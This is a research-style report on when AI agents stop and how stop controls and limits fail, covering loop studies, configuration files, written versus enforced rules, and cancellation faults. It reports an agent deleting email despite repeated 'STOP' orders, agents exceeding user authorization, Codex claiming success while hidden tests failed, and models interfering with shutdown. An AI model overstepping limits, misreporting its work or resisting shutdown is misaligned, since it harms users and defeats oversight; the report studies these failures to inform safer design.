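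The researchers applied it to 6,549 Python projects on GitHub, each built with at least one of eight agent frameworks (libraries that supply ready-made parts of a harness). The graph analysis produced 340 candidates, and a language model filtered these down to 74. Two researchers separately examined all 74 and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six loops had a bound that the software missed, such as a counter outside the loop or a framework's default limit of three iterations.

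| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 |
| Tool calls without a bound | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a limit on turns | 14 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Repeated launching, delegation or evaluation of agents | 5 |

LangGraph and AutoGen accounted for 45 of the 68 cases. In both frameworks, developers create loops by calling functions that connect steps or agents, so the code may contain no "while" statement to alert a reviewer.

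All 68 cases lacked a strong bound, but the researchers required this to confirm a case, so the figure doesn't show that missing bounds are the most common cause. Under their other labels, which overlap, a tool's results controlled the retries in 28 cases, the model's output controlled the ending in 26, and 23 had no exit. Most of the loops therefore seem to have had an exit that the program might never take.

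The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned, but this is not a failure rate for agents in use. The researchers looked for loops that could run without limit and did not measure how often any of them did. A project with such a loop might have thousands of users or none, and almost every run might end normally because the model calls no more tools. The sample also leaves out private software, other programming languages and agents built without one of the eight frameworks.

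The study's definition excludes some late stops. The scan leaves out agents whose lack of progress can't be detected from the code alone, such as one that keeps rewording the same search. It also leaves out prompts designed to make the model use a lot of computation, and floods of network traffic.

Even within its scope, the scan missed seven real loops that the researchers found when they checked the extra warnings from two simpler methods based on language models. The filtering step was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs with the same model and settings. A developer whose project passes one scan therefore has only limited assurance that it contains no such loops.

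### Endings that the configuration file leaves out

Developers often describe an agent in a configuration file, which can list its model, instructions, tools and limits. Reading that file might seem a good way to find out when the agent will stop. Liu examined 663 such files from GitHub and identified six ways of ending a run besides an explicit tool for finishing. Only some of them are bounds:

| What ends the work | Is it a bound? |
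|---|---|
| A cap on iterations | Yes |
| A cap on rounds of conversation | Yes |
| A set phrase in the model's output | No, because the model may never write it |
| Logic inside the framework | It depends on the framework |
| The last step of a workflow with no way back | Not a numerical limit, but no step can repeat |
| A ban on delegating to other agents | No, because the agent can continue by itself |

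The six stopping conditions differ greatly in how well they let someone predict when a run will end, although Liu treats them as functionally equivalent because each can stop the loop and return what the agent has so far. A run capped at 20 iterations will end by the twentieth, but a run that stops only on a closing phrase could continue indefinitely.

Liu also calls these mechanisms "invisible at the YAML level" (YAML is a common format for configuration files). This is slightly overstated, because 86 of the files contained a cap on iterations. But the framework's own logic is in its Python code, so someone who reads only the configuration won't see it.

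In a larger set of 835 valid configurations, Liu's checking software found 88 that had no finishing tool and none of the alternatives. Another 95 had no finishing tool but capped the number of iterations, and 300 relied on the framework to end the run. Some of the 88 may still finish normally if the model replies without requesting a tool.

The missing pieces may also be elsewhere in the project. Liu sampled 50 errors that the software had reported, which included missing instructions and models as well as missing endings. In 23 of them, the missing item was elsewhere in the project's code or in the settings of the computer running it. A configuration file with no limit is therefore weak evidence that the agent has none. Even when the file sets a limit, the reader needs to know which loop it covers before taking it as more than weak evidence that the agent will stop.

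### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

In 2026, an AI agent without an effective limit ran up a $50,000 cloud bill at a financial-services company. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the report for a security news site, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts the details.

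The company had assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. The agent's formatting tool failed on a record that contained a corrupted null value (a damaged version of the marker that databases use for missing data). With no attacker involved, the agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It could also write to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions before anyone stopped it.

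A bookkeeper who found an unreadable entry would probably try once or twice, then set it aside and ask someone. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues that the agent should have stopped and called for help when the tool failed. Stopping at the first error would be too strict, because a second attempt often fixes a temporary fault. With a limit on attempts, the agent can retry a busy service a few times without retrying a damaged record indefinitely.

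The figures come to about $3.30 per call and more than four calls a second. Liu says a typical language model call takes one to three seconds. If these were model calls, the agent was probably making several at once, because it could have made at most about 3,600 in an hour one at a time. In that case, a cap on each chain of calls might not have limited the total. A cap of 100 calls on the whole job would have kept the bill to about $330 at the same average price.

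A spending alert may come too late to stop such a run. On Amazon's cloud, the activity log records a call within minutes, but the cost doesn't appear in the billing data until a day later, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026).

### What a default limit means to developers and to users

Popular frameworks provide limits. LangChain and CrewAI can cap iterations, LangGraph has a recursion limit, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. LangChain's documentation warns that disabling its cap may cause an infinite loop. Hou and colleagues still found loops with no effective limit in projects built with each of the four.

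A developer who sees a "maximum turns" setting may assume from its name that it limits everything the agent does, but it may apply only to one inner agent, or the developer may have written another loop around it. A default limit makes this mistake easier because the developer never has to decide which loop it should cover. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks apply default limits to the whole repeating path and report any cycle those limits don't cover.

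Users of the finished product normally never see the setting, so they have to guess from the product's behaviour whether there is a limit. Someone who assumes that any commercial product will give up after a few failures may leave a stuck agent running overnight. Someone else may give an agent a long job and find that it stopped after three iterations because the developer never changed the default.

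The same default may therefore lead a developer to expect an agent to stop when it never does, and may also stop an agent when its user doesn't expect it. How often either happens is unknown, because Hou and colleagues and Liu studied code and configuration files and did not ask people what they expected. To avoid this mistake, a developer can trace which loop a setting covers, but a user may find no limit to inspect in the product's settings.

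## Limits users write, and what enforces them

A user who finds no limit in an agent's settings can write one, such as "ask me before deleting anything" or "stop after ten files", into the request. Sometimes a program checks the agent's actions against that limit. More often the limit is only text the model reads, so it works only if the model follows it.

### An instruction and a rule in the agent loop

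Suppose a user wants to keep a coding agent from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work in the version-control program Git. They can type "never delete a branch" into the conversation. The model reads that sentence before each reply, which makes it less likely to request a deletion. If the model requests one anyway, the sentence can't stop the harness from running the command.

The user could instead add a deny rule to the harness's settings. The harness compares each requested command with the rule and blocks any that match, whatever the model has read or concluded. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that the program enforces permission rules, while written instructions affect only what the model tries to do.

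Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. If the user types "don't push", this reviewer blocks attempts to push code to a shared server. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that the reviewer rereads this boundary from the conversation at every check, and that Claude Code does not store it as a rule. When a conversation grows too long, the harness shortens it by summarising older messages, which is called compaction. If compaction removes the user's message, the boundary can be lost.

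| Where the user puts "never delete a branch" | What applies it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | The model doing the work | The model misreads it, puts something else first or no longer has the text |
| In the conversation, with auto mode on | A second model as well | Compaction removes the message, or the second model misjudges the command |
| In a deny rule | The harness | The rule does not cover the command used, or the software has a fault |

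A deny rule that works blocks the action but does not end the run. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. A user who expects a forbidden action to end the run will therefore see it stop later than expected.

Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default when Anthropic measured how long it worked before stopping. Recent versions instead normally start terminal sessions in auto mode, which also nudges the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. Claude Code shows a notice the first time, but a user who misses it may still expect the old pauses.

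### Why the two look the same

Developers often keep standing instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) collected security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Yan found that a built-in control could fully enforce about 4% to 16% of the rules, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule.

A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. The built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they can match commands and file paths but can't check the files being saved for secrets. They also can't enforce a rule that allowed the agent to delete a team only after all its members had shut down, because the harness can't check whether the members have shut down when it receives the deletion request.

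A developer can't tell from the wording which rules have a control that can enforce them. Yan's classifier, a language model, found a matching control for 23% of the rules that began with "never" and 19% of those with "do not", and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. The classifier overcounted matches, so the true shares are probably lower. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" because a developer who adds a rule gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce it. Yan did not examine whether developers had switched on the available controls or protected their projects in other ways.

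Many of these files also contain stopping conditions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found rules about verifying work before declaring it done in 49.7% of repositories, more than for any other specific subject. Unless the developer adds a separate checker, the model that did the work also judges whether it has verified enough.

### How well agents follow written limits

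Agents often stay within limits that nothing enforces. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents small projects with temptations built in, such as a destructive shortcut. A separate program, the gate, blocked and recorded forbidden requests. The agents made such a request in only 5 of the 90 trials that used the gate, three without a file of written rules and two with one. All five involved the same agent, and the gate blocked every request. These attempts were too few to show whether the written rules made a difference.

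The rules affected when one agent reported its work finished. On ordinary programming tasks, OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 99.0% on hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete with all tests passing, although more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests failed. Codex had followed a rule that clashed with the task, and its own tests did pass. The other three agents followed the task and lost less than 2.5 points. The 11 steps came from only four projects, so they do not show how often Codex would make the same choice.

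*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested written stopping rules more directly, mainly on small models. The agents searched for evidence and judged whether each result was useful. When told how many steps they had, they tended to answer at the deadline, even if they had judged the results useless. Showing them a running count of useless results at every step did not make them stop based on that count. A program can enforce a rule based on the count exactly, which makes the stopping point predictable but not always better. On several models, telling the agent its step limit led to at least as many correct answers as enforcing the rule.

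Larger models also exceed what users have allowed. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents went beyond the user's authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The tasks were designed to leave unauthorized routes open, so the rate in everyday use may be quite different. Still, users can easily mistake an instruction that works four times out of five for a firm limit, because they have seen it work and have little reason to ask what enforces it.

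### Thirty incidents with coding agents

A later study, *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), examined cases in which a boundary had failed. It drew on GitHub issues, where users publicly report software problems, about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

Yan selected the cases in two rounds. The first search returned 137 reports. Yan read 16 of them closely and kept 13. One of these contained accounts from three people, so the round produced 15 episodes. A broader search returned 1,161 reports. A script ranked them by signs of a consequential action, a stated expectation and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan then read the 90 highest-ranked reports not already included and kept 15 more, for a total of 30 episodes.

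Each person had relied on what Yan calls a "perceived control contract", the boundary that made them willing to let the agent proceed without asking again. People drew this boundary from product documentation, settings, their own written instructions and the agent's past behaviour. They almost never mentioned which of these the software would actually enforce. Yan sorted the episodes by the gap between what the person relied on and what the software did:

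| Kind of gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules in a subfolder loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool, so edits made by other means bypassed them |
| Unseen capability: the person did not know the software could do something | 5 | A background feature woke a display 42 times overnight |
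| Soft instruction treated as hard: the person relied on written words as if something enforced them | 5 | An agent told to show old files before deleting them deleted thousands of current notes |
| Broken hard control: the person understood the control correctly, but it failed | 3 | A product listed 14 deny rules as active, yet the agent deleted a branch twice |

Only five episodes came from treating an instruction as an enforced rule. Advising people to use real controls would not have been enough in the 17 cases of unclear enforcement, because many of the users already had such controls and misjudged what they covered. The user with the 14 deny rules had even checked that they were active.

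These counts can't be used to estimate how common each gap is. Yan deliberately chose well-documented cases, and new kinds of failure were still appearing when the reading stopped. One person coded all the episodes, with an AI assistant proposing categories, and a planned check of that person's consistency never took place. Another coder might have divided the episodes differently, especially where an instruction was ambiguous. For example, the request about old files had no punctuation, and a commenter pointed out that it could be misread.

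No report described anyone noticing the problem before the action began, partly because a report had to include a consequential action or change. Cases where someone spotted the problem in time to prevent it would seldom have qualified. People noticed during the action in 9 episodes, afterwards but before further effects in 5, and only after damage in 16. The 16 late discoveries are more informative, since an episode could qualify whether the person noticed early or late in the action.

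### When stopping did not settle the matter

Intervening contained the problem fully in 6 of the 30 episodes and partly in 8. It failed in 8, nobody tried in 5, and the outcome is unknown in 3. Three of the cases show different ways a stop can go wrong.

In the first, a Codex user limited an hourly schedule to 17 runs, then counted 116 in the logs. The schedule should have finished within a day, but 116 hourly runs would take almost five. The user had set the limit in the product's settings, as someone who distrusts written instructions should. Yan classifies this as a broken hard control, but the count comes from the user's own reading of the logs.

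In the second case, a Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a Git command that restored files to an earlier version, without checking for unsaved work. "Stop" can mean "end this action" or "undo what you've done", and the agent did both. A person helping at the same desk would probably have stopped and asked what the user meant.

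In the third, a Codex user stopped a compaction step that had stalled. Stopping it didn't remove what had triggered compaction, so the user's next message started it again.

In three episodes, the software instead blocked an action the user had clearly authorized and offered no way to proceed. One Codex setting gave the agent full access and turned off approval requests, but a hidden setting for the individual task still blocked deletions. Because the agent could not ask, the user could not approve them. Another user pressed Continue after a safety block, and the logs recorded 15 identical terminations. When users can't see which control applies, an agent can therefore stop earlier than they expect as well as later.

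Yan draws three design requirements from the episodes:

- **Show where a permission applies.** When a person hands over a task, the interface should name whatever enforces each boundary, say what the boundary applies to and how long it lasts, and warn of anything that could disable it.
- **Make the result of stopping visible.** The interface should separate completed actions from cancelled ones. For a recurring task, it should show a running count and the next stopping condition.
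- **State which state a recovery restores.** Before offering Continue, the interface should show what will run again, and whether it will restore the conversation, the files or both.

The second requirement would have let the owner of the schedule see the count pass 17 without searching the logs. But no one has tested these designs with users, and Yan presents them as requirements to test. Most of the people in the reports were experienced developers, and those who described changing their habits afterwards had moved towards mechanisms they could inspect. One added a program that checks every write by a secondary agent before it happens. People without programming skills would depend more on the interface.

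### Expecting the agent to "steamroll"

The people in these reports had trusted a boundary that failed, but the professionals studied in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) were much more suspicious. In the study, 16 software engineers, researchers and designers planned a project lasting several months. Each spent 20 minutes writing a specification for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, in varying order, and then discussed the differences in an interview.

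The specifications for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 for a colleague. Participants gave a colleague a goal and let them decide how to reach it, but gave the AI detailed steps because they expected it to follow instructions literally and keep going when it should pause. One participant assumed that an AI "will just steamroll right ahead so how do you have it stop?" Another thought that an AI unsure which direction to take would pick one and commit to it fully.

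To prevent this, participants added check-ins and what Petridis and colleagues call "tripwires", conditions that require the AI to pause. One specification called for a daily briefing on what the AI had learned and what it would do next. Another required the AI to wait for approval of its search criteria before starting a literature review. Some participants also wanted check-ins so they could keep up with the AI.

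Participants mostly expected the agent to stop too late, but one feared that it would take the easiest route and "prematurely" declare the task done. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) offers some support for that fear. On one benchmark, agents chose to stop in 65.6% of runs, at a median of 32% of the available budget. Users who write specifications only to restrain the agent could therefore be unprepared for it to stop too early, which is the more likely failure on some tasks.

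The suspicion in this study and the trust shown in the incident reports may conflict less than they seem to, because a person can expect an agent to keep running by default and still believe it will pause if told to. The tripwires were sentences for a model to read, so participants who distrusted the AI's judgement still relied on it to recognise when to pause. A human colleague who forgot a check-in might be reminded by the next calendar entry, but a sentence in a specification has no such backup unless a program schedules the pause.

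Petridis and colleagues never ran the specifications, so nobody knows whether the tripwires would have worked. Their 16 participants all worked at the researchers' own institution and had extensive experience with AI. Less experienced users might write no tripwires at all. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* provides some indirect evidence in favour of check-ins. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. But the agents that asked may have been more careful in other ways too, so the difference does not prove that asking prevented the errors.

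### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, the Meta safety researcher whose agent deleted her email in February 2026, had written a tripwire of this kind. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. She had reason to think this would work, because the same arrangement had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

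Yue's real inbox was much larger. She explained that its size triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. The agent then began deleting messages. One of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", so it was now set to stop when no old mail was left.

Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that she could not stop it until she had killed all the processes on her computer. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

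Both her original instruction and her typed orders depended on the model reading and following them. Killing the processes did not.

The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the agent as having ignored a safety rule. That description is misleading if, as Yue says, compaction had removed the rule from the model's text, because the rule was no longer there to ignore. In that case, more forceful wording would not have helped, but an approval requirement held by the harness would have survived. The explanation is Yue's own, and the press accounts repeat it without independent technical evidence.

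OpenClaw's documentation, in a version from after the incident, describes guardrails in the model's standing instructions as "soft guidance only" and attributes firm enforcement to controls such as command approvals and tool restrictions. But in the standard setup for a single trusted user, commands run without approval prompts. If Yue's version had the same default, only her written instruction required the agent to wait.

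The agent later wrote that it had violated the instruction and promised not to do it again. By itself, that promise was only more text in the conversation, so another compaction could remove it too.

### Predictions nobody has tested

No published study appears to have asked people to predict when a language-model agent will stop and then compared their predictions with what the agent did. In Yan's reports, people describe their surprise, but they wrote after things had gone wrong and may have remembered their expectations as firmer than they were. Petridis and colleagues recorded expectations in advance but had no agent run to compare them with.

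In the closest test, reported in *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted how strongly their written instructions would bring out traits such as empathy in a chatbot. Their predictions rose and fell with the measured traits, but they consistently misjudged the strength. People who write "check with me often" might likewise be right that the agent will pause more, but wrong about how much more. This is a guess, because a trait can vary by degrees, while a single missed pause can be enough to cause harm, as when an agent deletes an inbox before asking.

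## What keeps running after the user presses stop

Summer Yue could not stop her OpenClaw agent from deleting email until she killed the processes on her computer. Most users rely on a Stop button instead. Pressing it sends a request through several programs, and any of them can keep running after the screen shows that the agent has stopped.

### From the button to the outside world

Suppose an agent has to email invoices to 200 customers. It starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, and gives it half of the list. Each agent runs a command that sends one invoice a second to an email service, which holds every message for ten seconds before delivering it. After 60 seconds the user notices a wrong price and presses Stop. By then customers have received 100 invoices, another 20 are waiting at the email service, and 80 have not left the computer.

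The user expects no more invoices to arrive. How many do arrive depends on how far the request travels:

| What the request stops | Invoices that still arrive |
|---|---|
| The agent loops only | 100 |
| The loops and the main agent's command | 60 |
| The loops and both commands | 20 |
| The loops, both commands and the email queue | 0 |

The interface could show "stopped" in all four cases. A harness can end its agent loop by making no further requests to the model, but this doesn't stop a command that is already running.

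In Crewroom, for example, a 30-second command finished after the harness had reported it as aborted. Joshi got the same result in all three runs. The agent loop did stop, since the harness made no new request to the model, but the harness then waited for the command to finish and exited with code 0, which by convention means success. A person reading the screen would have thought the command never finished, and a program checking the exit code would have treated the run as uninterrupted.

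The incorrect report can cause more trouble if the user resumes the task. A model told that the invoice command was aborted could reasonably run it again and send some customers a second invoice.

When Joshi killed the whole harness instead, the command ended with it, again in three runs out of three. But Joshi saw commands keep running after a crash in other harnesses, so killing the harness does not reliably end the command everywhere. The tests were only a few runs of one private application by its own developer, so they show that a command can keep running after a stop but not how often this happens.

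Pressing stop may also stop the wrong program. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three command-line coding agents. They found that a task's identifier can belong to a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself, so the process can keep running after a stop is reported.

If the agent uses sub-agents, something has to pass the stop request on to them. In the system described in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a coordinating model can name a subtask that is going wrong, and the program running the sub-agents kills that subtask's process, even if the sub-agent is stuck. However, later steps that were waiting for the subtask can then go ahead with a placeholder marked "cancelled" instead of its result, unless the coordinating model also removes their connection to it. If the last step of the invoice job is to send an accountant the total, the accountant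 could receive a total for half the customers.

### Cancellation that depends on a check

Many programs use cooperative cancellation, in which a stop request ends the work only if the work's own code responds to it. A cooperative version of the invoice command might look like this:

```
for each invoice:
    if someone has requested a stop:
        leave the loop
    send the invoice
```

If the command never checks whether the user has pressed Stop, it sends every invoice on its list. If it checks only once per batch of 50, up to 50 more invoices can go out after the user presses Stop. A user who expects the command to end at once makes the same mistake as the beginning programmers who thought a "while" loop tests its condition continuously.

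*Nexus* (2026), a report by Nexilume Research on its own platform for running agents, compares two versions of a task, one that checks for cancellation before adding each record to a file and one that never checks. Both versions had twelve stages, each of which waited 200 milliseconds and then added a record. The researchers ran each version 12 times and requested cancellation after the third record.

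| Version | Stages completed | Stages completed after the platform acknowledged the request | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before every record | 3 | 0 | Cancelled |
| Never checks | 12 | 8 or 9 | Cancelled |

As expected, the code without a check ran to the end. But the platform gave both versions the same status and charged nothing for any of the runs, so the extra work was visible only in the file.

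Cooperative cancellation is useful because killing a program at an arbitrary moment can leave a file half written, or a payment taken with no order recorded. For the same reason, some systems let a task postpone its own cancellation. *A Design Space Exploration of Async/Await* (2026), which compares seven systems for running many tasks at once, gives the examples of Swift and the Python library Trio, where a task can shield itself temporarily to finish cleaning up. Some of the activity after a user presses stop is therefore deliberate cleanup that an immediate halt would prevent.

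The seven systems also deliver the cancellation request differently. In Swift, a task can check whether it has been cancelled. Trio raises an error inside the task the next time the task runs, and keeps doing so until the task ends. Python's standard asyncio library raises the error once, so a task that discards the error can keep running.

Programmers can accidentally discard the error that signals a cancellation. *AegisAsync* (2026) examines a program that tries a fallback when its main method fails. If the cancellation arrives during the fallback, a handler meant to catch any error catches it, and the program reports an ordinary failure. That can be worse than ignoring the request, because other code may respond to a failure by trying again.

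*Composable Building Blocks for Resilient Asynchronous Code* (2026) describes JavaScript tools that avoid this by treating cancellation separately. They never retry a cancelled call, and they drop one still waiting in a queue. But they treat a timeout as a failure worth retrying, so if the first attempt is still running, a retry could do the work twice.

### Four faults in agent frameworks

*Stop Means Stop*, by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan, tests whether such problems occur in six agent frameworks, which cover four ways of scheduling work and two programming languages. For each test, Khan wrote the smallest program that could show the fault and decided beforehand what would count as a failure. The programs used no language model, and their only actions were writing entries to a log, so the log showed exactly when each action happened.

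The tests looked for four faults:

- **Orphaned work:** someone cancels a run, but a tool that had already started still acts.
- **Work that outlives a timeout:** the framework reports that time has run out, and the action happens afterwards.
- **Replayed steps:** a step sends an email and then pauses for approval. When approval arrives, the framework starts the step again from the top and sends a second email.
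- **Parallel branches that continue:** an approval request pauses one branch of the work while another branch in the same step goes ahead. If the person then says no, the other branch has already acted.

| Framework | Orphaned work | Outlives a timeout | Replayed steps | Parallel branch continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
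| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes | No, but see below | Not tested | No approval before actions |

In all six frameworks, some work kept running after cancellation, though not for every kind of tool. In LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's, cancellation worked when the tool regularly handed control back to Python's scheduler. It failed when the same tool ran on a separate thread, which the scheduler cannot interrupt. A user pressing Stop normally can't tell which kind of tool is running.

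The frameworks differed most over timeouts. OpenAI's framework does not allow a time limit on a tool it can't stop, so a developer learns of the problem before anyone uses the agent. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the work has finished. That avoids a false report, but the user waits past the deadline and the action still happens. In Joshi's harness, a command with a three-second limit produced a timeout message but ran to completion, holding up the agent for 45 seconds. Joshi tried this only once.

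Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running work that many developers would consider a sturdier choice. Temporal did not replay completed steps, but it delivers a cancellation only to tasks that regularly signal that they are still running. A task that sent these signals stopped without acting, while an otherwise identical task that never sent them acted after it was cancelled.

These tests establish that the faults exist but give no idea of how often users meet them. For parallel branches, Khan went further and ran four language models on three tasks that were likely to cause the fault. An action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

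| Model | Runs with an action during the pause, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The models differed because the fault occurs only when a model requests the sensitive action and another action together. Every time a model did so, the other action went ahead. In customer-service tasks that Khan had not written, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time, so the overall rate of 18% is probably much too high for everyday use. And because that rate is for approval pauses, it cannot be used to estimate how often a Stop button fails.

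The evidence on cancellation from real use consists of two public bug reports. In one, part of a LangGraph agent did not stop when cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex task ran to completion after it was cancelled or timed out. Khan treats such reports as proof that the faults occur outside the tests, not as a measure of how common they are. Many users would never find out that an action happened after they pressed Stop, so they wouldn't report it.

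### A gate in front of every action

Khan's proposed fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve every tool action immediately before it happens. When the user cancels a run, SoundGate records the cancellation and rejects all later requests from that run. It does not stop the work itself, so in the invoice example both commands might keep going through their lists, but SoundGate would block each remaining invoice and the 80 on the computer would stay there.

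With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 runs produced an action during the pause. In 20 customer-service conversations, SoundGate added about one millisecond to each change the agent made and blocked none of the 20 legitimate changes. A version that saves its records to disk, so that they survive a crash, typically took about 7 to 11 milliseconds.

SoundGate's larger drawback is the developer time it requires. Connecting a tool takes about 22 lines of Python, but the developer has to find every tool that can change something and route it through the gate. Any tool they miss can still act after a stop. On Linux, developers can also block the agent's network access to everything except SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly instead of acting unnoticed.

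SoundGate cannot recall an invoice it has already let through. If SoundGate breaks down, tools must treat no answer as a refusal, so an agent may stop making changes when its user expects it to continue. Khan designed both the tests and the repair, and the results would be more convincing if someone else reproduced them on a product in use.

### Work that another service has accepted

Nothing on the user's computer can reach the 20 invoices at the email service. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a user would reasonably think the work was over. An agent has placed a message in another company's queue. The controlling program then receives confirmation of the cancellation, withdraws the agent's access and detects that the agent's process has ended. But the message is still in the queue, where a remote worker can act on it.

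Each of the three signs is accurate but proves less than it seems to:

| Sign | What it proves | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of the cancellation | A service received the request or tried to act on it | The work itself, and anything it has passed on |
| Withdrawn access | One credential no longer works | Jobs already accepted, and other credentials created from it |
| Ended process | One program is no longer running | Queued messages, scheduled jobs and work on other computers |

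Shutting down the remote worker would stop the message but could also interrupt work for other people. Zhu and Wang instead propose withdrawing one user's authority. The system issues no new permissions under that authority, every service refuses further actions that depend on it, and the services account for messages still in transit between them. The system then reports that the authority can cause no more actions, that some work is still active, or that it doesn't know, and it never counts a lack of response as a successful stop.

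In a small set of simulated cases, Zhu and Wang found that late actions went through when the system only requested cancellation or only stopped issuing permissions. The actions failed when the receiving service also refused them. If a service offered no way to check or block its pending work, the result would remain permanently unknown. An "unknown" status is less reassuring than "cancelled", but the user would at least know to contact the service.

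### Halting a program and sending the model a message

A typed request to stop takes effect only if the model acts on it, as the user who typed "STOP" to Gemini CLI found, whereas halting the program does not depend on the model. The two can be hard to tell apart because the message box and the Stop button are often side by side.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents respond to messages sent mid-task. Its test, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. Each agent began with a request that was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive. After about 60% of the actions it would have taken uninterrupted, it received a message that added a detail, corrected a mistake or withdrew a requirement. The researchers then checked the outcome against the updated request.

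When the message added a detail, success ranged from about 23% for Mistral Large 3 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus also succeeded on just over half of the corrected requests. Most models scored close to zero on those if they did not receive the correction, so the messages helped. Withdrawing a requirement made less difference, because agents that did not receive the withdrawal often succeeded anyway. Agents that did receive it mainly benefited by finishing sooner.

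Some of the failures had causes other than the agent ignoring the user. In the comparison runs, the agents never received the full, correct request, so those runs do not show how many tasks the agents would have failed if the user had not changed their mind. The models also date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

An agent's acknowledgement of a new instruction is weak evidence that it has changed what it is doing. In one failure, a user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the journey should start from Randyland. The agent could acknowledge the new starting point and still leave the old one in the map's form, so its answer described the wrong journey. Similarly, an agent that replies "I'll stop sending invoices" may not have stopped the command that sends them.

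InterruptBench did not test telling an agent to abandon its task. Its "retractions" only drop one detail of a request, so the results don't measure how often a typed "stop" works. Stopping might be easier than revising, since the model only has to request no further actions. But if a command is already running, the model has to recognise this and request another action to end it. In some experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is a further reason to give users a stop control that does not depend on the model.

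### What developers document and what the law asks for

Users cannot always find out whether such a control exists. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of public information about 30 deployed agents, found no documented way to stop several of them, even though they acted autonomously. Those agents may still have a stop control, but an undocumented one may not help a user in a hurry. Even developers can struggle to stop their own systems. In September 2026, one run at OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop.

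Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act's high-risk category includes certain systems used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

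An agent that tidies an inbox or sends invoices would not normally count as high-risk, so most of the products discussed here fall outside Article 14. Where it does apply, stopping in "a safe state" means more than stopping quickly. Killing a payment program halfway through a transfer could leave the money in neither account. A system that finished the transfer and did not start another would stop later, but might meet the requirement better. The person who pressed the button would still need to know that the current transfer was going through.

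## How wording and display change users' predictions

Someone who presses Stop in the middle of a payment can predict what will happen next only from the screen's wording and display. Researchers have tested several wordings and displays with users, nearly always for household rules. For agents, there are many proposals but few user tests.

### "If" against "when" and "while"

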